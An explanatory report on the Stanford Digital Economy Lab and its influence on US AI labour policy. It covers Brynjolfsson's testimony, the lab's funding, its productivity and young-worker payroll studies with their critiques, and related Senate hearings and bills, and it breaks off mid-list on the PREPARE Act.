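# The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's influence on AI labor and economic policy

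## What is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and what has its director told Congress?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is a research group at Stanford University that studies how digital technology, especially artificial intelligence, changes productivity, jobs and wages. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has directed it since its launch in 2020, the year he came to Stanford after three decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). American legislators and officials have since consulted the lab's researchers as they debate how AI is affecting work and how government should respond.

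The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research co-sponsors it. On its home page, the lab commits to ensuring that people end up "more empowered, not displaced" as machines improve. Alex "Sandy" Pentland leads its work on digital society, and Christie Ko is executive director. Bharat Chandar wrote "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025) with Brynjolfsson and Chen. That paper, called the payroll study from here on, found that opportunities were shrinking for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

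Foundations, companies and individual donors pay for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's work. On its *Support* page, the lab thanks 21 companies, including Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM, Accenture and McKinsey, all of which sell AI or advice about it. It also thanks the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, and philanthropies worried about AI's dangers, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A shorter list on the home page has five companies, three of them missing from the longer one, so neither list is complete. ADP, the US payroll company whose anonymized records the payroll study uses, appears on both. The lab does not list the amounts, and companies can contribute in kind as well as in cash. Its *Advisory Group* includes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and the head of Google Research.

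Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps firms find uses for generative AI. One of his partners there, the researcher Andrew McAfee, discloses the connection in a footnote to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) and invites readers to get in touch. A company like this does better when executives expect AI to raise productivity, and Brynjolfsson has long predicted as a scholar that it will. Legislators should know about this business interest when they hear his prediction, though it does not make the prediction wrong.

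### Some terms

Much of the lab's research relies on estimates of AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Brynjolfsson's usual example is the radiologist, whose job he and his colleagues divided into 26 tasks. Software can read scans well but is little help in advising patients, so the job is partly exposed. Exposure does not measure actual use, so the job is just as exposed in a hospital that has no AI.

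Exposure to AI also doesn't determine whether workers gain or lose. Software that reads a scan in place of the radiologist automates the work, while software that marks a suspicious shadow and helps the radiologist reach a better diagnosis complements it.

Influence on government also takes different forms. Economists have access when they testify or brief officials, and they are cited when officials print their numbers in a report. Policy uptake means that a recommendation has become law or practice, though legislators may have wanted the measure before an economist recommended it.

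### The 2019 testimony

Brynjolfsson's best-documented appearance before Congress predates the lab. On September 24, 2019, he testified to the House science committee as director of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, and said his views were his alone. The other witnesses came from the NSF, the staffing company ManpowerGroup and Ivy Tech Community College, according to MIT IDE's *Erik Brynjolfsson Goes to Washington* (2019). The hearing is evidence of his access to Congress and of the ideas he brought to Stanford, but not of the lab's influence.

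In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Brynjolfsson (2019) named weak productivity growth and too much inequality as two urgent problems. Productivity, or output per hour of work, had grown by over 2.4 percent a year between 1995 and 2005 but by less than 1.3 percent a year since, despite striking advances in AI. He told the committee that when American factories first installed electric motors, they gained almost nothing for 30 years because managers kept layouts designed around a central steam engine. Productivity doubled once a new generation of managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor into assembly lines. He argued that AI needed a similar reorganization, along with new skills and new businesses, to raise productivity.

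Brynjolfsson argued that no economic law guarantees that everyone shares in growth. Median income had barely risen since the late 1990s, and deaths from suicide and drugs were rising among the less educated Americans whose tasks technology had taken over. He did not expect mass unemployment or the disappearance of many occupations, but he thought nearly all occupations would change.

Five recommendations followed:

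- Reinvent education around skills that machines lack, such as creativity, leadership and caring, from primary school through vocational and lifelong learning.
- Rebalance the treatment of capital and labor, including in the tax code.
- Restore federal spending on research, where other countries were gaining on the United States.
- Admit more highly skilled immigrants. Brynjolfsson had asked his MIT students what to tell Washington about AI, and all of them chose this.
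- Support new businesses, by reforming occupational licensing and by separating health insurance from employment, among other means.

None of the five requests Brynjolfsson made to Congress in 2019 concerned government statistics or better data on AI and work. The committee he later co-chaired made such data a central request.

### Access since the lab's founding

A general web search finds no congressional testimony by Brynjolfsson other than the 2019 hearing, but it could miss a written statement in committee records. Congress has stayed interested in the subject, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and the workforce on July 29, 2026. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, spoke there for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, about the evidence and the gaps in measurement.

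The lab's director, Brynjolfsson, also advised Congress more formally through the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the government under a congressional charter. Congress requested a study of AI and the workforce from the Academies, not the lab, in the 2021 defense authorization act, and the NSF sponsored it. Brynjolfsson co-chaired the study committee with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. The committee's report came out in November 2024 under the same title as the 2019 testimony.

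*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) lists 11 findings in its summary. Several restate the 2019 argument that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, that its full benefits need new skills and new forms of organization, and that the gains may not raise most workers' wages. The report's committee went further on uncertainty, describing three possible futures. In the first, AI squeezes middle-skill workers and raises demand for elite experts. In the second, which the committee judged unlikely in the near future, AI outcompetes people at nearly everything. In the third, which is more speculative, AI helps workers with less formal training take on expert tasks.

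In 2019 Brynjolfsson told Congress that people outperformed machines at most tasks and would "almost surely continue to do so for decades". Only five years later, his committee wrote that AI might soon equal or exceed people at proofreading, summarizing large collections of documents, making illustrations and writing some legal papers. The forecast that people would keep their lead for decades has held up poorly, though the forecast about mass unemployment has done better so far.

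The committee wrote that AI's effect on aggregate productivity "remains minimal", but that some estimates suggested annual growth in gross domestic product could double, from about 1.4 to 3 percent. When the co-chairs presented the report in a webinar, Bloomberg Law covered it under the headline *AI Could Double Productivity Within Decade, Top Researchers Say* (2025). That is a far larger claim than the one in the report's summary, since ten years of growth at 3 percent would raise output by only about 34 percent.

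The committee's practical requests concerned measurement. Blatt (2024), in *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*, the Academies' announcement, lists them as "opportunities", a softer word than recommendations:

- partnerships between government and companies to share real-time data on skills, wages and training
- measurement of AI adoption by industry and region
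- measurement of effects on marginalized groups
- a possible new nonprofit, chartered by the government, to combine public and private data

The last would make a permanent institution of something the lab already does with ADP, studying the labor market through a private company's records.

Other contacts have been less official. In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, held a virtual panel where Brynjolfsson and Chandar discussed the payroll study. MacKenzie promoted the panel in *ARI Endorses Sen. Banks' AI and Jobs Bill*, which backed the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a Senate bill to improve the Labor Department's data and forecasts on AI and jobs. The group had also organized a letter asking the Labor Secretary for better data, signed by more than 40 economists and policy experts. The group used the lab's research to argue for legislation, but its announcement mentions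 no officials at the panel, so the event is a poor example of a government briefing.

Brynjolfsson also serves on a task force that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner co-chair. It is a private venture of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness. OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy is also a member. SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) presents the task force's preliminary findings, which describe overall employment as generally strong, with some contraction in entry-level jobs exposed to AI and continuing debate over AI's role. The members also concluded that existing labor data are too slow and too coarse to track the changes. The National Academies committee held the same view, but Brynjolfsson and Mitchell served on both bodies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The task force planned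 to issue policy recommendations later in 2026.

### Productivity since the testimony

Brynjolfsson explains slow growth with the productivity J-curve, a term he coined with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), the three had earlier asked why astonishing technologies coincided with disappointing productivity statistics. The J-curve attributes this to investment that statisticians largely miss. A firm that adopts AI must redesign its routines and retrain its staff. Statisticians count the hours spent on this as work but don't count the improved routines as output.

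Staff at a hypothetical firm work 100 hours and sell 100 units. In the first year with AI, they spend 10 of those hours on reorganization, and the other 90 yield 90 units. In the second year, the new routines raise the yield from 100 hours to 115 units.

| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units sold | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Value of new routines and skills, in units | 0 | 10 | 0 |
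| Measured output per hour | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Output per hour with that investment counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 28 percent. When the hidden investment is counted, productivity stays flat and then rises by 15 percent. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, and their graph is shaped like a J.

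The theory fits almost any growth figure unless someone measures the hidden investment separately, since weak growth can mean that firms are still investing and strong growth can mean that the investment has paid off. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) also summarized several rival explanations for weak growth: the boom that ended around 2004 was a one-time gain from installing computers, today's inventions matter less than plumbing and electricity did, or good ideas have become harder to develop.

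Robert Gordon, the economist best known for the first two of these views, made a public bet with Brynjolfsson. Brynjolfsson wagered that productivity in private nonfarm business would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. According to McAfee, Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. The stakes are $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that he thought of it as "more of a reputational bet".

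Brynjolfsson is ahead of Gordon. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), reported productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, but only equal to the American average since 1947. If growth slowed to about 1.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade, the average since the end of 2019 would still reach 1.8 percent. Gordon needs growth to fall close to its 2010s rate. The third quarter of 2026 helped Brynjolfsson further, with growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

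A newer claim of Brynjolfsson's has weaker support. In February 2026 he argued that the economy was passing from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase", but he cautioned that several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm the trend (Fortune, 2026). Growth has not yet confirmed it. Productivity grew at annual rates of 0.8 and 1.4 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, before a strong third quarter. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter, which is no faster than the average since 2019. In the slightly broader business sector, growth slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025.

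The warning about inequality looks stronger. In the second quarter of 2026, workers' pay made up 52.9 percent of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, productivity rose 2.2 percent while hourly pay fell 0.1 percent after inflation. Workers are not sharing in this growth, though the figures do not show that AI is the cause.

How much of the productivity gain comes from AI is in dispute, and the bet cannot settle it, because Brynjolfsson wins at 1.8 percent whatever the reason. Gordon expected the pandemic to raise productivity slightly by speeding up digitization, according to the blog irvingwb (2021). In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists explained the latest strength without mentioning AI. They said output was growing well while weak hiring and a slow-growing labor force held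 down hours. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its growth figure for the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, partly because it had lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. It had not revised output. AI may be one reason that firms hire less, but the productivity figures alone cannot show it.

The timing makes it hard to credit chatbots with the recent productivity gains. The National Academies committee called AI's aggregate effect minimal in late 2024, a year in which business productivity grew by 3 percent. Rock, who expects Brynjolfsson to win, told McAfee that the gains now visible probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, likewise expect the gains from generative AI to come later, and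 they call their evidence suggestive. Syverson (2026), who wrote the J-curve paper with Brynjolfsson and Rock, is more reserved than either of them. He finds convincing case studies of AI raising productivity in particular businesses, but on the wider relationship between AI and productivity he writes that "we do not yet know for sure".

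## What do the lab's main studies find about AI and work, and how well do they hold up?

One of the lab's two best-known studies of AI and work found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced workers most. The other found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, because an employer whose novices become more productive may hire more of them or fewer.

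### Generative AI at Work

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines and used chat to answer technical questions from small businesses in the United States. An assistant built on an OpenAI language model suggested replies during each chat, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

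The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, because it had a limited budget and only two people to train the agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had just gained access with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained about 30 percent, and agents with the assistant and two months on the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant's developer had trained it on chats by top performers, so veterans had less to learn from it.

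These gains may not carry over to every support desk. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on wages or on how many people the software company hired, so they could not tell whether the assistant created or destroyed jobs.

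### The payroll study step by step

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies employment directly, using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million American workers. The August 2026 version covers only full-time employees under 70 at firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, leaving between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Using a fixed set of firms prevents new ADP customers from being counted as job growth, but it excludes firms that opened or closed in those years.

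The authors then sorted occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by AI exposure. Their main ratings come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-4 to judge how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to such models. Finally, they divided workers into six age groups, the youngest aged 22 to 25, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They report six findings:

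1. There is no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles is 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.
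4. Employers hired fewer young people. They did not lose more of the ones they had.
5. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment was flat or rising.
6. Base pay hardly diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and stock.

The 19 percent comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose the more exposed and less exposed occupations each employed 1,000 young workers in November 2022. By June 2026 employment had fallen about 11 percent in the first group, to 890, and risen about 10 percent in the second, to 1,100. The exposed occupations are 210 workers short of keeping pace, which is 19 percent of 1,100:

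1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

The 19 percent figure is a gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may be young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the less exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent.

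The fifth finding is the paper's most direct evidence of a mechanism. It relies on data about conversations with Claude from Anthropic, whose chief executive advises the lab. Claude itself classifies each conversation as automating a task or helping a person do it. In occupations one standard deviation higher in automation, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for young workers, and the difference was steadily smaller for older age groups.

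Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which students learn from textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which workers pick up through experience. The customer-support study fits this explanation poorly, since the AI assistant seemed to pass on the best agents' tacit knowledge.

### Why the published figures do not form a series

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) first reported a relative decline of 13 percent in August 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised it to 16 percent that November. Both figures came from regressions that compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of a company cutting hiring equally in every kind of job. The 2026 figure of 19 percent includes no such adjustment, so the rise from 16 to 19 percent may not mean that the decline worsened.

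| Version | Data through | Published figure | Adjusts for firm-level shocks? | Gap on the simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Yes | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Yes | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | No | 19% |

The 2025 percentages also look slightly too high, because the regressions give results in log points, and a fall of x log points equals a decline of 1 − e^(−x/100). The August estimate of 11.7 log points is therefore a decline of about 11 percent, and the November estimate of 15 log points is a decline of about 14 percent.

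More seriously, the adjusted result has weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings and filled in missing occupations. When they applied the August 2025 sample rules to the new data, the decline in the most exposed quintile was about 5 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The decline in the second most exposed quintile was about 12 percent and statistically significant. If AI exposure were driving the decline, one would expect the most exposed group to have the largest drop.

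In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they now prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modeling choices. That measure is easier to check, but it leaves out the adjustment that made the original result persuasive. They acknowledge in their summary that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to modeling choices, and they call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI".

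### Hiring fell before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the downturn began too early for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, one of the lab's funders. They analyzed 238 million online job postings and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies that August.

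A general hiring freeze can also look like a problem specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire no one for a year, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly conceded the point about timing. After they adjusted for firm-wide hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they attributed earlier declines at least partly to other causes.

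In August they added a longer comparison. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 had fallen back to roughly its 2018–2019 level. It then fell about another 17 points, whereas a correction after a hiring boom should have stopped at the earlier level. They also found a similar divergence in jobs that require no degree, where the aging effect should distort the comparison less.

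Tucker's work at the Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), supports the direction of the finding. It used administrative records that match employees to employers. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employment in less exposed industries held steady. Hiring dropped immediately, which is suspiciously fast given how slowly companies adopted AI. Tucker also found some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic.

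### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet blame the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases, which began in March 2022 and were the sharpest in four decades. About 38 percent of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI are in information, finance or professional services, industries they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed quintile.

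Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile of occupations trailed that in the least exposed from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers firms in ADP's records since 2018.

| Accounting for | Shortfall in percentage points |
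|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. By the study's measure, occupations exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates on average, because construction and similar work is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. But the measure reflects rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases affected office work.

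Using a different approach, Tucker estimated that monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked. Rates probably contributed to the decline, but they are a poor explanation for most of it.

### Remote work

Occupations that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between how well an occupation suits remote work and how exposed it is to AI, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They argue that remote work makes novices harder to supervise and train, and so less attractive to hire.

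Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work predicted similar falls in junior workers' share of new hires. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

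Other research has found a similar pattern. According to Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026), unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent before the pandemic to 3.7 percent since 2022, and economists at the New York Fed traced the rise mainly to jobs that people can do from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation on ADP's data and got the opposite result. By 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires relative to 2019, while remote work predicted no fall. But the same calculation shows a shortfall of about 0.6 points in 2018, long before ChatGPT, so differences of that size can arise without generative AI.

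Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified junior workers by role, while the payroll team used payroll records and identified them by age, and these differences could matter. The payroll team also found declines in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk, which remote work cannot easily explain. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market. The economist David Deming combines the two explanations in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning. He argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that machines could then take over.

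### Education

The result weakens most when the analysis accounts for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The shortfall then drops by about half, to 9.1 points, and is only weakly significant. Among the larger set of firms observed since 2021, it drops from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is no longer significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that worse schooling during the pandemic did not drive their results. They now concede that education could be a rival explanation, but argue it could equally be how AI causes harm, since formal education mostly teaches codified knowledge. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the two ends of a range.

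ADP's data can't show which end is closer to the truth, because education and AI exposure overlap heavily. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates. The divergence also appears in occupations with few graduates, which counts against bad schooling as the whole explanation. But Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that young adults' employment rates have lagged behind those of other workers at every level of education, so some of their trouble probably has causes other than college and AI.

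### Larger gaps than in national surveys

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations compared with the American economy. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in ADP's data, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The margin of error on the survey's figure includes zero.

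In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fall behind in ADP's data but are well ahead in the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the Census Bureau changed the survey's weighting in 2024, but without the weights the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's figure. They accept that the size of the divergence appears specific to their sample, so officials should not quote the 19 percent as a national estimate.

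Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that AI exposure was related to changes in employment or unemployment. This conflicts less than it seems to with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job loss and in which 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample. Yale used the government's monthly household survey, which covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages, while ADP's data include at least 250,000 people in the youngest group. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Dallas Fed, 2026) used other data and likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

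### Exposure and actual use

Most of these comparisons rely on exposure ratings, which do not measure actual use. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. They found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, Humlum and Vestergaard did find a decline in employment among early-career workers, but their comparisons showed that AI was not the cause.

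This is strong evidence against a large early effect in Denmark, though American employers may have behaved differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that firms that adopt AI differ from others to begin with, and that some firms may stop hiring in anticipation of AI before they use it. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss the resulting drop in hiring.

The payroll study cannot run the Danish test because ADP hides the identity of its clients, so the study instead compares states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. Heavy-use states may differ in other ways, including how much of their workforce is in technology, so this comparison too is only suggestive.

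Outside researchers cannot recheck the payroll records because ADP does not allow the lab to release them, but the lab publishes occupation-level results on a monthly dashboard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the ideal source would be frequently updated records of all employment in the country, with each worker's age and occupation.

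## How have governments and international bodies used the lab's findings and data?

Witnesses at two US Senate hearings in the summer of 2026 cited the lab's research and drew cautious conclusions from it. They worked for think tanks, so their testimony shows that senators heard the findings, not that any government accepted them. Two hearings are a small sample of official use, since the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund also write about AI and jobs. The Senate's response has focused more on collecting better data than on protecting young workers.

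### Old figures in new testimony

On June 11, 2026, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute told the Senate Banking Committee that the payroll study was arguably the strongest on how AI is affecting early-career workers. Rinehart (2026) reported in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older workers' employment rose 6 to 9 percent.

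Those figures come from the August 2025 version of the study. Before the hearing, the researchers had revised the paper and had written that causes other than AI probably explained some of the decline before 2024. Rinehart mentioned neither the revision nor the other causes. He also repeated the firm-adjusted result, which did not weaken until the August 2026 revision, two months after he spoke.

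Rinehart also gave the committee contrary evidence, including an analysis in which Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab found no strong sign of AI's effects in the government's household survey. He offered his own explanation of how AI could be hurting young workers without doing any of their work. Chatbots let people apply for hundreds of jobs at once, so employers find it harder to tell who is serious, and applicants without a track record or contacts suffer most.

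Rinehart's testimony also covered the lab's customer-support study, again in an early version, which reported an average productivity gain of 14 percent instead of the published 15 percent. He treated the larger gains of less experienced workers, in this study and others, as a reason to doubt that AI will widen wage inequality. The customer-support study had no data on wages. Elsewhere in his testimony, he warned that gains on particular tasks do not automatically raise pay, but he did not apply that warning to his argument about inequality.

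Much larger numbers, based on much weaker evidence, also circulate in Congress. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee minority staff, says that nearly 100 million American jobs could disappear within ten years. Aides to Senator Bernie Sanders produced the figure by asking ChatGPT which tasks in federal job descriptions AI and automation could perform, and they acknowledged the limits of asking a chatbot. The payroll study provides no comparable forecast because it measures only past employment.

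### The July 2026 hearing

On July 29, 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center testified to the Senate subcommittee on employment and workplace safety. She used the payroll study more cautiously than its authors had presented it in November 2025.

Palagashvili began with the workforce as a whole, saying that about 95 percent of firms that use AI reported no change in total employment. Forty-four percent used it to augment workers, 10 percent to replace tasks and 11 percent to create new ones. She then said the clearest evidence of potential concern was among young people entering highly exposed occupations, citing the November 2025 version of the payroll study and a study from Anthropic but giving no figures from either.

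She added that neither study had found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers. The payroll study could not have found one, because payroll records include only people with jobs.

Palagashvili doubted that AI was the main cause, because hiring had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release and young people in less exposed groups had also done worse. She did not mention the study's contrast between using AI to automate work and using it to complement workers, which a general slowdown in hiring does not obviously explain.

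Brynjolfsson and colleagues soon moved closer to her position. In November 2025, they had described their results as early, large-scale evidence consistent with AI disproportionately affecting entry-level workers. Two weeks after the hearing, they stressed that they had not shown AI to be the cause.

Palagashvili's more original objection is that payroll records leave out the self-employed. A 24-year-old designer who would once have joined an agency might now freelance and find clients online. ADP's records would show one fewer young employee, just as they would if she were out of work.

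Palagashvili had evidence that such moves are becoming more common. From early 2024 to early 2026, applications to start businesses that showed no plans to hire rose 26.8 percent in sectors exposed to AI, but fell 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. In the exposed sectors, applications for businesses likely to hire fell 6.4 percent. The number of self-employed people without staff was 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022–2023 in the ten most exposed occupations, but hardly changed in the ten least exposed.

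This is a real gap in the payroll data, but it is probably too small to explain the study's result. None of her figures is specific to workers in their early twenties, and many applications never become working businesses. In her example, 5.6 percent of management analysts worked for themselves without staff in 2022–2023, and 7.0 percent did in early 2026. If young workers in exposed jobs had moved into self-employment to the same extent, that would account for 1.4 workers in every 100, while the version of the study she cited found a relative decline of 16 percent.

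A move into self-employment could still be an effect of AI. Palagashvili suggested that AI makes it cheaper to work alone by doing research, drafting and analysis that once required colleagues, though she stressed that her evidence was not causal. If so, AI would still have drawn the young designer away from payroll employment, but she would have work.

### The campaign for better data

Rinehart and Palagashvili both asked Congress for better data. Economists who disagree about much else concerning AI had already made a joint request for it to the Labor Department. On September 9, 2025, the month after the payroll study first appeared, Acemoglu, Altonji, Autor and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer*, urged the department to make monitoring AI's effects a top priority. The signatories included Brynjolfsson, Chandar, Palagashvili, four Nobel laureates and two former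 chairs of the Federal Reserve. They cited the National Academies report that Brynjolfsson co-chaired, but not the payroll study.

The economists' main request was to improve the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. They wanted a larger sample, better response rates and a supplement about AI with questions on entry-level work and training. Fewer people answer the survey than a decade ago, and the government last enlarged its sample in 2001, from 50,000 households to 60,000. Doubling the number of households would cut sampling error by about 29 percent, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. That matters most for small groups such as 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI. The economists also asked for improvements to O*NET, the federal database of the tasks in each occupation, which researchers use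 to estimate AI exposure.

#### The Clarity Act

Two months later, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced a bill that took a different approach. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, including how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The department would publish the results.

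The economists had not asked for compulsory reporting, and the senators gave a different source for the idea. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, they cited forecasts about AI in the workplace, especially a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. Amodei advises the lab, but the forecast is his own, and the payroll study quotes part of it in the introduction without testing it.

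Companies may be unable to supply the numbers the bill requires. If a firm loses a large customer, installs a chatbot and cuts 100 support jobs in the same quarter, nobody can say with confidence how many of the 100 it should report. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, raises this doubt in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, its review of six bills on AI and work introduced between March 2025 and March 2026.

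#### The PREPARE Act

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, is closer to the economists' request. The US Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would:

- add or improve questions about AI in five federal surveys, including the Current Population Survey
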